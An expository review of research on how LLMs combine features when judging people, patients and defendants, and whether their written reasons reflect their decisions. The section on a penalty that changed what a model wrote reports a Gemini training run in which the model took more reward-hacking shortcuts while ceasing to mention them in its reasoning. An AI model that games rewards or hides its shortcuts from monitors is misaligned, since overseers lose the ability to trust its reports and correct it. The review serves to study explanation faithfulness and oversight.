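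An LLM that can represent an interaction between features may still not use one in some kinds of decision. If it does use one, its written explanation may omit it.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often LLMs use interactions when they judge people. They generated 10,000 fictional Indians who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion and caste. Thirteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families rated each person on 82 questionnaire items, such as whether "this person is the life of the party". The researchers then fitted an additive regression to the ratings, with a coefficient for each attribute value and no product terms. For 738 pairs of values, they checked whether the ratings of people with both values differed from the regression's predictions by more than chance would explain.

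An average of only 3.0% of the identity pairs showed an interaction on trait scores such as anxiety and extraversion, and 7.5% did on individual questionnaire items. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest departures from a simple sum in every model. The models could have combined identities in many other ways, but their judgments mostly looked like sums. However, the percentages count only the interactions that the test could detect. When Rahul and colleagues changed the labels within otherwise identical descriptions, they also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. Their main sample had too little data to test for that interaction.

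They also show why a common test for interactions fails. Many audits report an interaction when two traits together make a larger difference than either alone, but this also happens when the effects simply add. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims 4 points higher than Hindus on depression. If these effects add, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from a Hindu man, which is further than either difference alone. On simulated data with no interactions, this test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 pairs, while comparison with an additive prediction flagged an average of 0.09. For the same reason, an LLM's comment that two risk factors together are worse than either alone is not evidence that it gives the combination any effect beyond the sum of the two.

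A linear surrogate model would miss any interactions an LLM uses. *IDEA* (2026) estimates them by querying the LLM about many combinations of factors. Some of the interactions such methods find may be of little use. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) broke down the scores that LLMs give to possible next words into the joint effects of parts of the prompt. Joint effects that two LLMs shared were usually much stronger than those found in only one, which more often involved many inputs and largely cancelled each other out, as noise would.

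### Interactions in simulated juries

Some decisions seem more likely to depend on combinations of features. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 LLMs play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, which produced more than 400,000 verdicts with reasons. Each LLM took on 12 juror profiles, with ideologies from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and judged each defendant with and without a statement to the court. Wu converted the verdicts into severity scores from 0 to 15 and measured how much the statement reduced the severity.

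One predictor, "background fit", is the juror's ideology multiplied by a score for whether the defendant's background appeals more to conservatives (negative) or liberals (positive). Neither score alone shows whether the juror and defendant match, but their product does. For a juror at −4, the fit is +12 with a defendant at −3 and −12 with a defendant at +3.

For most of the LLMs, a better fit was associated with a significantly larger reduction in severity, and none showed a significant association in the opposite direction. The regression includes the product of ideology and background but not their separate effects, so the product's coefficient could include part of ideology's own effect.

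In a second regression, Wu added products of fit and the statement's ratings for emotional force and remorse. For GPT-5.5, with every predictor converted to a common scale, the coefficients were −2.792 for emotion, −2.966 for remorse and +4.687 for their product, all highly significant. The coefficient for this product was positive and significant for 8 of the 20 models, so in those models emotion reduced the severity more when the statement also expressed more remorse. The product of all three factors was not significant for any model.

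The negative coefficients are weak evidence that emotion or remorse alone can backfire, though Wu also takes them as a sign of this. Because the regression includes products of ratings, emotion's coefficient describes how the prediction changes with emotion when remorse is rated zero, but the ratings only go from 1 to 5. A product also rises and falls with both of its ratings, so the regression may have trouble dividing the weight between the product and the ratings, as with blood pressure readings from both arms.

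The jurors' written reasons sometimes hint at these effects. One of GPT-5 Mini's jurors wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". But a reader can't tell from this whether the juror would have trusted a different defendant just as much. Showing that the match between juror and defendant matters requires many verdicts, with the two varied separately. Wu also had the LLMs redo any verdict that didn't fit the reasons given for it, so agreement between verdicts and reasons is weak evidence of how the models decided.

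*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tests more directly what models report, using twenty puzzles with only two numerical features. In some, such as checkerboards, neither feature is much use without the other. Claude Opus 4.6 received 160 labelled points, predicted the labels of 40 more, and described its rule in words and as a formula. In 6 puzzles, both the predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In another 4, the predictions largely matched but the rule did not, so Claude had used a pattern that it described wrongly. In the other 10, neither matched.

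### Accuracy with hospital records and notes

A model's ability to combine features improves its predictions only if interactions matter in the data and the model captures them correctly. Most comparisons between LLMs and conventional models don't isolate this effect, because they measure overall accuracy, which also depends on what the model has learned about the subject and how many examples it was given. The conventional models are usually tree-based models or neural networks, which can also find interactions without anyone specifying them.

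*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that includes LightGBM and XGBoost. The models predicted whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients in Boston would need intensive care within 24 hours. The LLMs received 1,500 records from each dataset as lists of named values, sometimes with examples of up to five similar patients whose outcomes were known.

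The trees predicted much better than GPT-4, as the table below shows, and GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing. The examples raised GPT-4's AUROC only slightly, from 0.629 to 0.638 on the first task and from 0.602 to 0.610 on the second. GPT-4's probabilities were also worse than the trees'. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.251 and 0.219 on the two tasks, against 0.134 and 0.042 for the trees. The discharge task may have favoured the trees somewhat, because Brown and colleagues used the same kind of model to choose 15 of its features. Both LLMs are also several generations old.

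*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on structured records of 17 measurements, such as vital signs, taken over a hospital stay, and on free-text notes written by doctors and nurses. The conventional models, which did not include logistic regression, were trained on data from 8,750 patients.

| Study | Prediction | Input | LLM | AUROC | Trained model | AUROC |
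|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Discharge within 24 hours | Structured | GPT-4 | 0.629 | Boosted trees | 0.847 |
| Brown and colleagues | Intensive care within 24 hours | Structured | GPT-4 | 0.602 | Boosted trees | 0.894 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | Structured | GPT-4o | 0.860 | AdaCare | 0.943 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | Structured | GPT-5 | 0.657 | LSTM | 0.825 |
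| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | Notes from first 24 hours | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.908 | GatorTron | 0.880 |

AdaCare and LSTM are neural networks for data that change over time. GatorTron is an older language model for medical text, which Zhu and colleagues trained further on the task. The trained models did clearly better on structured records. But when AdaCare was trained on only ten patients, its AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.943 to 0.800, below GPT-4o's 0.860. GPT-4o needed a carefully designed prompt with examples to reach that score, and scored 0.762 without the examples.

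The LLMs had no training on the task but did at least as well on notes as the specialised model. An LLM can read a doctor's note directly, whereas a regression can't use one until someone turns it into features, and adding product terms doesn't change that. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. The test set had 200 patients, of whom 20 died, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.05, and the gap between 0.908 and 0.880 could easily be chance.

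Zhu and colleagues also report AUROCs of up to 0.979 for identifying deaths from discharge summaries. Doctors write those summaries after the outcome, so the results measure an LLM's reading ability rather than its ability to predict. The researchers removed words such as "deceased", but other clues remain.

More information did not always help. GPT-5's AUROC for readmission was 0.863 from discharge notes alone, but fell to 0.738 when it was also given the structured record. A model that combined the two sources well would have ignored any information that didn't improve its predictions.

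Clinicians examined a sample of the LLMs' mistakes. In a missed high-risk case, the only such case in the sample, the model had listed the right risk factors but underestimated their combined weight. It may have mishandled interactions between the factors, or it may equally have failed to add up their separate effects.

### Very small training sets

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, compared logistic regression and four other conventional models, including TabPFN, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had only 10, 20 or 50 patients to learn from and was tested on 400 others. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to the lymph nodes, and the subtype of acute leukaemia. All three datasets became public after the LLMs' training data ended, so the LLMs couldn't have memorised the answers.

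With 10 training patients, both LLMs ranked cases significantly better than every conventional model on all three tasks, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94. The conventional models needed about 50 patients to do as well. The LLMs' results also depended much less on which patients were in the training set.

To find out why, Bigan and Dufour removed the context. They replaced names such as "creatinine" with codes such as "C1", rescaled the values, and labelled the outcomes 0 and 1. The numerical patterns stayed the same, but the LLMs' advantage disappeared. So the advantage came from some prior knowledge of what high creatinine means for a patient with sepsis, not from a better ability to find patterns, including interactions, in a handful of cases. Such knowledge is an advantage for rare diseases, where there may never be many cases to learn from.

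The LLMs' raw probabilities were unusable because nearly all were close to 0 or 1. A standard correction based on the training patients made them about as well calibrated as those of the best conventional models. Bigan and Dufour hold shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models.

### Many columns without names

In their main experiments, Garnelo and Czarnecki tested the opposite case, in which an LLM has more examples but no context. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 training tables with numbered columns and asked it to classify new rows in a single response, without tools. They also ran eight conventional models, including logistic regression, on the same data.

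The researchers first had to exclude datasets that Claude had memorised. To find these, they hid every row of one class and asked Claude to classify those rows. A model that learned only from the remaining rows would never give the hidden label, but Claude recovered it almost perfectly for the well-known iris and breast cancer datasets. A high score on a well-known public dataset is therefore weak evidence that an LLM can predict.

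On the 11 retained datasets, Claude's average accuracy was about 64%. It scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best conventional model. Shortening the numbers didn't help, nor did asking for fewer predictions at a time. Difficulty reading the tables didn't explain the shortfall either, since Claude could find and copy the answer when one of up to 60 columns contained it.

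The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki mixed the original columns into new ones with random weights, which roughly preserves the information while changing how many columns carry it. As the number of columns rose, every conventional model stayed level or improved. Claude got worse, and on most datasets it did no better than guessing the most common class from about 16 columns onwards. The same thing happened when they spread simple two-feature patterns over as many as 64 columns. Claude's unlimited freedom to combine features didn't help here, because the task required combining many columns and Claude couldn't do it.

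The columns had no meaningful names, so Claude couldn't use what it had learned about medicine or credit. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well an LLM would predict from a heart record in plain English, or with tools. An LLM with tools could fit a logistic regression to the table, but the prediction would then come from the regression.

Garnelo and Czarnecki also looked for a familiar model that behaved like Claude. In the two-feature puzzles, a method that predicts from nearby points gave the same answer as Claude 91.6% of the time. On the larger tables, they tried 252 versions of conventional models, and the closest agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions, so none of these simpler models could serve as a description of what Claude was doing. Part of the disagreement may be random, because the researchers used a setting that lets Claude's answers vary from run to run.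 Making a conventional model guess the most common class more often as columns were added improved the match by less than one percentage point.

### Results from late 2026

Newer LLMs are better than older ones at classifying records without examples. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) measured this with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the classes. A perfect score is 100. GPT-6 Luna scored 62.5, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52.2, and the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 44.0. An earlier version of TabPFN, a model built for tabular data, scored 57.3 with 16 labelled examples, 69.3 with 64, and 76.4 with as many as it could take. GPT-6 Luna's general knowledge therefore helped as much as somewhere between 16 and 64 labelled examples, and TabPFN overtook it with more data.

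Purpose-built models have improved too. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports results on TabArena, a benchmark of real datasets that uses head-to-head comparisons to give models chess-style ratings. TabPFN-3.5 is rated several hundred points above XGBoost, even when XGBoost is tuned. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) introduces a model that ranks first on eight such benchmarks, although its lead over the best rival is within the margin of error on the six that use chess-style ratings. Someone who cares only about accuracy, and has structured records with plenty of labelled examples, would therefore usually choose one of these models, which provide neither coefficients nor written reasons.

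## Whether a model's written reasons match its decisions

Someone who wants reasons with a prediction may prefer an LLM to a more accurate model that gives none. But the reasons explain the prediction only if the LLM relied on the factors given in them.

### How an LLM produces an answer and its reasons

An LLM writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then the software picks one, usually one of the most likely, and adds it to the text. The model then calculates new probabilities from the longer text.

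Suppose a prompt about the first heart patient asks for the answer before the reasons. The model writes "NO" and then generates its reasons as a continuation of text that now includes "NO". The man has normal blood pressure, so a likely continuation is that normal blood pressure makes heart disease less probable. The model's training text contained many sentences like that, so it could write one even if blood pressure had no effect on the answer.

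If the model writes its reasons before its answer, they become part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But the patient's record is still in the input, and the model can keep drawing on it directly. The answer might depend on the patient's sex, for example, even if the reasons never mention it. Many recent LLMs also write a long *chain of thought* before they reply. They generate it the same way, so it can also leave out factors that influenced the answer.

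Training doesn't ensure that the reasons are accurate either. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next token of existing text and then reward it for responses that people prefer or that an automatic check marks as correct. Neither stage compares the model's reasons with its internal calculations. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues add in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) that common training methods never reward a model for correctly predicting how it would respond in a separate conversation.

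A regression's coefficients always match its prediction because the prediction is calculated from them. If we delete the 1.3 for a flat ST segment from the made-up regression, the first patient's risk falls from 38% to 14%. But if an LLM answers "NO" before giving its reasons, we can delete or rewrite the whole paragraph of reasons without changing the answer.

The model's written reasons may still reflect how it reached its answer. When an LLM writes a new token, its layers can use the intermediate results they calculated for earlier tokens, including some information about what led to "NO". Only experiments can show how much of that information ends up in the reasons.

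### Predicting a model's next answer

One such experiment tests whether the reasons help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. In the 2026 study that the heart patients came from, Mayne and colleagues ran this experiment on 18 LLMs from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, and the LLMs predicted outcomes such as diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, or whether an employee would leave. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about which group of pedestrians a car should hit.

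The two records in each pair come from the real data and differ in at most two features, like the two heart patients. Some earlier tests inserted random words or had an LLM make up the changes, which can produce patient records that make no medical sense.

The LLM under test answers the first case and gives its reasons. Another LLM, the *predictor*, sees the first case, the answer and the second case, and guesses how the tested LLM will answer the second. It guesses once without the reasons and once with them. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

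NSG = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without reasons) / (1 − accuracy without reasons)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.30. A score of 1 means the reasons made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive scores, ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows six of these models. The last column gives the proportion of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

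| Model | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons | NSG | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.2's reasons therefore corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, but the predictors were still wrong about 18 times in 100. Anyone who does the arithmetic with a regression's coefficients would score 100% on this measure.

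Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, because an LLM may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names the model's most common answer. It would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the gap in both cases.

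Without the model's reasons, the predictors expected its answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With the reasons, this fell to 12% to 20%. The reasons may often have helped by showing that the first case wasn't a close call, which tells the reader little about how the model weighs each feature.

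The reasons helped stronger predictors less, mostly because those models guessed better without them. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 percentage points, while the three smaller open models gained 11 or 12.

Larger models didn't always give more useful reasons. The score rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved slightly, and GPT-5.2 didn't improve.

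### Misleading reasons, and reasons from other models

The explanations that misled every predictor made up roughly 5–15% of the total. In one example from the moral dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and the reasons it gave were that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight on again, and would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

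When the models judged records, their explanations rarely seemed to hide social bias in this way. On the income task, an explanation was about one and a half times as likely to mislead when the second person had a different education, but differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. On the breast cancer task, a difference in radiation therapy increased that likelihood the most, although the degree of malignancy had more influence on the models' answers. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the relevant features.

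The average score also differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma 3 models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so the predictors would have done better without its reasons.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model has any special knowledge of its own decisions by replacing its reasons with those of a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for each source of reasons, averaged over the top three models in each family.

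| Family | Model's own reasons | Another model's reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 points |

Every model family did better with its own reasons, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The Gemma 3 models had this advantage even though they don't write a chain of thought, so being able to reread one can't explain it in their case. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of introspection.

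But the advantage is small. About nine tenths of the benefit remained when the reasons came from a model that had no part in the decision. If predictors are right about 72% of the time without any reasons, 3 points of NSG amount to less than one more correct prediction in 100. The other model's reasons may often be accurate too, since LLMs learn from similar text and probably judge many patients in similar ways. But a predictor seems to learn mostly how LLMs in general would judge such a patient, and only a little about the particular model that made the decision.

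### Do the reasons help people?

All of those predictors were LLMs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) includes people as well, and its results are consistent with the earlier ones. Hong and Roth collected answers and reasons from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B for yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" They then changed each question in several ways. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car.

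In the human part of the study, participants saw 50 of GPT-4's answers, each with seven follow-up questions. They were told to predict how a "robot" would answer rather than give their own opinion. Their predictions were more accurate when they could see the reasons.

LLM judges improved too, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are larger than the 4 to 11 points in the experiment with patient records, but the two aren't directly comparable. An explanation of the cheetah answer may give the animal's top speed, which is much of the information needed to answer the question about a sports car. A patient's diagnosis depends on how the model weighs many facts together, and a list of the facts doesn't show how it weighs them.

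Some of the improvement may also come from how the answers were scored. On one type of follow-up, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without reasons, below the 50% expected from guessing. The judges could apparently decline to guess. If that counted as an error, the reasons could raise the score just by making the judges more willing to answer.

Hong and Roth also compared reasons that the model wrote before its answer with reasons it wrote afterwards. Reasons written first were no more informative, even though they can influence the answer. The weaker judge's average gain was 30.2 points with reasons written first and 31.5 with reasons written afterwards, and the difference was similarly small for the stronger judge. The type of follow-up question mattered more, and the types that made the reasons look most useful differed between the two judges. A single figure for how much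 explanations help therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers choose.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

A harder test is to ask the model what would have changed its answer. If an LLM rates a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as high risk, a doctor might ask what would have changed the rating to low risk, and the LLM might answer that a pressure of 110 would have been enough. With a regression, anyone can calculate such a threshold from the coefficients.

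The 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on datasets small enough to ask about every possible record. In one, the LLMs predicted income from age and education, which had 1,920 possible combinations. In the others, they predicted house prices and heart disease, each from four features. Because the researchers had each LLM's answer for every combination, they knew which changes to a record would flip the answer and which of those changes was smallest.

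Researchers asked each LLM to alter a record so that it would have given the opposite answer, then submitted the altered record in a new conversation. When they set no other conditions, the answer nearly always flipped (97% of the time on the income data), but the changes were usually much larger than necessary. On the heart data, o3 overshot by an average of half the distance between the two most extreme records. When asked for a house it would price above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That house flips the answer, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it about where the threshold lies.

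When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer, the models tended to change too little. Only 36% of the altered income records flipped the answer, and the models found the smallest sufficient change in 14.9% of cases on average across the three datasets. In a medical setting, this mistake could lead a doctor to tell a patient that a small improvement would change the model's assessment when it wouldn't.

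Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The reasoning models, including o3, could measure the distance between records almost perfectly. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were also stable. On the income data, 91.4% of the altered records that had failed to flip its answer still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought suggest another reason. The researchers read 30 of them and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer. It often wrote about the threshold of some other model that it couldn't examine. Telling the model to predict its own answer at each step raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions were often wrong.

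Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got much better results with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether one statement followed from another. It then had to make a minimal edit that would reverse its answer, and judged the edited text afresh.

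| Task | Family | Answers flipped, smallest model | Answers flipped, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Following statements | Llama 3 | 20% | 89% |
| Following statements | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

On average, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled. The larger models' edits also fell more often on the words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

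In one version of the task, each model first listed the words that had led to its answer and then edited only those words. In most settings, this version matched the human annotations most closely. But its success rate, averaged over all the models and both tasks, was 63%, compared with 62% without the list. A prompt can therefore make a model's account look more sensible to people without making it much more accurate.

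### Why the results differ

The two self-editing studies disagree partly because a small edit means different things in text and in numbers. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word of a review but may reverse its meaning, which can be much more than is needed to change the model's answer. In a patient's record, a model can lower the blood pressure by a single unit and fall just short of changing the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, but they couldn't check whether a smaller edit would also have worked, because there are too many possible texts to test.

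A model can also edit a review so that its own classification changes without having any information about how it classifies reviews. Nearly any competent reader would call a review positive if it says the film is engaging and enjoyable, so an edit that changes most readers' classification will probably change the model's too. General knowledge is less helpful for guessing whether a particular LLM predicts heart disease at a blood pressure of 140 or 150.

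The positive results of the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues also come from an easier question, in which a predictor only has to choose between two answers for a nearby case. The reasons can improve that guess without revealing a threshold. So an LLM's reasons can indicate which way it will decide and still be a poor guide to when its decision changes. These results are compatible with the more negative ones from the 2025 study, which also has Mayne as first author.

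Model size seems to matter mainly among weak models. The smallest models in the text study sometimes failed to write a usable edit, and the differences between capable models followed no clear pattern in either study by Mayne and colleagues. All of these experiments used earlier-generation models, so newer ones may do better.

### Whether the tests suit LLMs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that many tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions that don't hold for LLMs. One is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a single LLM can give different answers, with different reasons, to the same question. Another is that if a model treats two similar inputs differently, its reasoning must have changed. But removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, and such a change tells us little about its reasons.

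Many tests also delete the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. This assumes that each part of the input contributes separately to the answer. An LLM may instead answer from its general knowledge, and some still name a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Deletion can also make the text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

These are good reasons to distrust a test that deletes words and runs the model once. They apply less to the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which compared real records and estimated the effect of randomness. The researchers also tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, and the NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. As Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, if removing the words an explanation credits doesn't change the answer, the explanation may be wrong, rather than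 the test.

They also doubt that self-explanations come from introspection, because an LLM generates its reasons by the same process as its answer and has no separate information about that process. Models' small advantage in explaining themselves is some evidence against at least the strongest form of this view.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. For example, an LLM could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, or several LLMs could argue for different conclusions. The doctor would then treat the text as an argument about the patient and check it against the patient's records, so whether the text described the model's calculations wouldn't matter much.

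That seems a sensible use of LLMs, but it works only while the doctor gives no weight to the model's prediction. If the doctor takes a "NO" from the model into account, it matters again whether the stated reasons actually led to that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, and want actionability to complement faithfulness rather than replace it.

### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

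The models in these experiments had no obvious incentive to leave anything out of their reasons, but training can create one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Taking a shortcut, also known as *reward hacking*, means scoring well without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

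According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model used words about shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning over training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The 61% is based on a count of words, so it probably exaggerates the fall in the number of disclosed shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 80 of those, only a tenth fewer than at the start, and left about 46 unmentioned, about four times as many.

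Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts, and the amount of writing about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, but Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Training may also make explanations more faithful. Mayne and colleagues found signs that the later stages of training did this for one open model, Olmo 3, and they suggest using the NSG as a reward. This would reward a model for giving reasons that help others predict its answers, which ordinary training doesn't do.

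The Google result matters for anyone who tries to correct a biased LLM by changing its explanations. Suppose a bank notices that its LLM cites applicants' postcodes when it rejects loans, and penalises the model for mentioning them. The postcodes may disappear from the reasons but still influence the decisions. If the bank used a regression instead, it could remove the postcode and refit the model, and the postcode would no longer enter the calculation. The bank would still have to check whether other features, such as income, now partly stand in for the postcode.

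## Estimating a language model's weights from its answers

The bank could also find out whether postcodes influence its LLM by studying the LLM's decisions instead of its stated reasons. It would send the LLM thousands of invented loan applications with different postcodes, incomes and debts, record the decisions, and fit a regression that predicts them from those features. If the postcode gets a sizeable coefficient, it affects the decisions, whether or not it appears in the reasons.

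This regression is a surrogate model, which means it is fitted to the LLM's answers instead of to whether borrowers repaid, as an ordinary credit model would be. Its coefficients are the LLM's *inferred weights*. Researchers can compare these with the LLM's *stated weights*, its own description of how much each feature affects its answers.

Inferred weights can avoid a problem with ordinary coefficients, which may not measure a feature's effect. Women who take blood pressure drugs differ from other women in many ways, so the coefficient for the drugs in PREDICT doesn't measure the drugs' effect. But a researcher who invents loan applications can choose each feature at random, independently of the others. Applicants from different postcodes then have the same mix of incomes and debts, apart from chance, so any systematic difference in the LLM's answers must come from the postcode. The coefficient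 then measures the postcode's effect on the LLM's answer, but gives no information about who actually repays.

### Policy capturing

Psychologists developed this method to study human experts, who, like language models, can't show anyone their rules. In *policy capturing*, an expert judges many cases and a regression estimates how much weight the expert gave each fact. The method belongs to the *lens model* of judgement, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work. In this model, people use cues they can observe to judge something they can't observe directly. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) gives the example of a 2003 study that compared guidelines for treating depression with the weights behind individual doctors' prescriptions.

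Researchers also asked experts how much weight they gave each cue. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarise this work in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, from Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review to more recent reviews. Experts have some insight into their own judgements, but their stated weights only partly match the inferred ones.

The match can be poor even when the expert has insight. The expert may judge inconsistently, which makes the inferred weights unreliable, or the researcher may have measured something other than what the expert had in mind. Chen and colleagues found signs of the second problem among 1,396 people who rated chatbot answers. People who said they valued an attribute, such as creativity, tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of it calculated from the text. An LLM's stated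 weights may look wrong for the same reasons.

### Weights for heart disease

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented 20,000 patients by drawing 20 risk factors at random. They described each patient in a short text and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for the patient's risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. They then fitted a linear regression to each model's 200,000 answers. The table shows some of the coefficients, in percentage points of risk.

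| Feature | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more year of age | +0.78 | +0.63 | +0.62 |
| Diabetes | +14.6 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Chronic kidney disease | +12.4 | +5.0 | +5.3 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | +7.0 | +7.6 | +7.0 |
| Current smoker | +5.4 | +6.1 | +2.6 |
| Waist-hip ratio higher by 0.1 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.03 |

Diabetes had three times as much weight in GPT-4's answers as in Gemini's. A higher waist-to-hip ratio is an established risk factor, but it made almost no difference to GPT-4's answers and no statistically significant difference to Gemini's. Any of the three models could still have listed it as a risk factor in a written explanation, since medical texts do.

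The regressions accounted for 68% to 88% of the variation in the answers (R² of 0.683 to 0.876). The rest comes from randomness and from anything a weighted sum can't express, and the resulting error can be large for an individual. One example prompt describes a 64-year-old woman with abnormal cholesterol and a family history of heart disease. The LLM estimated her risk at 9.5% three times in a row. Adding up the published coefficients gives 20% with GPT-4's regression, 16% with Claude's and 12% with Gemini's, so the regression's estimate is too high whichever model gave the answer.

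Han and colleagues also tested the regressions on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a health study. GPT-4's regression ranked people by risk slightly better than the standard American equations did. Its C-index, the equivalent of AUROC for events that happen over time, was 0.736, against 0.727. The advantage came from the extra risk factors, since a version limited to the factors in the American equations scored 0.724.

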